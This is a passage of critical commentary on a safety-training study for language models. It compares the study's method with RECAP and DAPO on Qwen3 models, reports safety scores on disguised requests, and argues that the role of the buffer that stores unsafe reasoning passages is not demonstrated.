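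The lead over RECAP is harder to interpret. With Qwen3-8B, the reimplementation of RECAP scored 80.2% for safety on disguised requests, slightly below DAPO's 82.8%. Peng and colleagues found a 10-point advantage over DAPO with the smaller Qwen3-4B, so the reimplementation may understate what RECAP can do. RECAP also differs from Zhang and colleagues' method in who wrote the unsafe reasoning, how old it is and where the program cuts it, and Zhang and colleagues did not vary these one at a time.

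The experiment also doesn't show that storage itself helps. Each training step uses 64 prompts, which the program takes from the buffer, using ordinary prompts only when the buffer is empty. If each draw removes a passage, as that rule implies, a full buffer lasts four steps, so it works as a short queue and does not accumulate states from many past policies. A run that trained on each unsafe passage immediately instead of storing it would probably visit nearly the same states.
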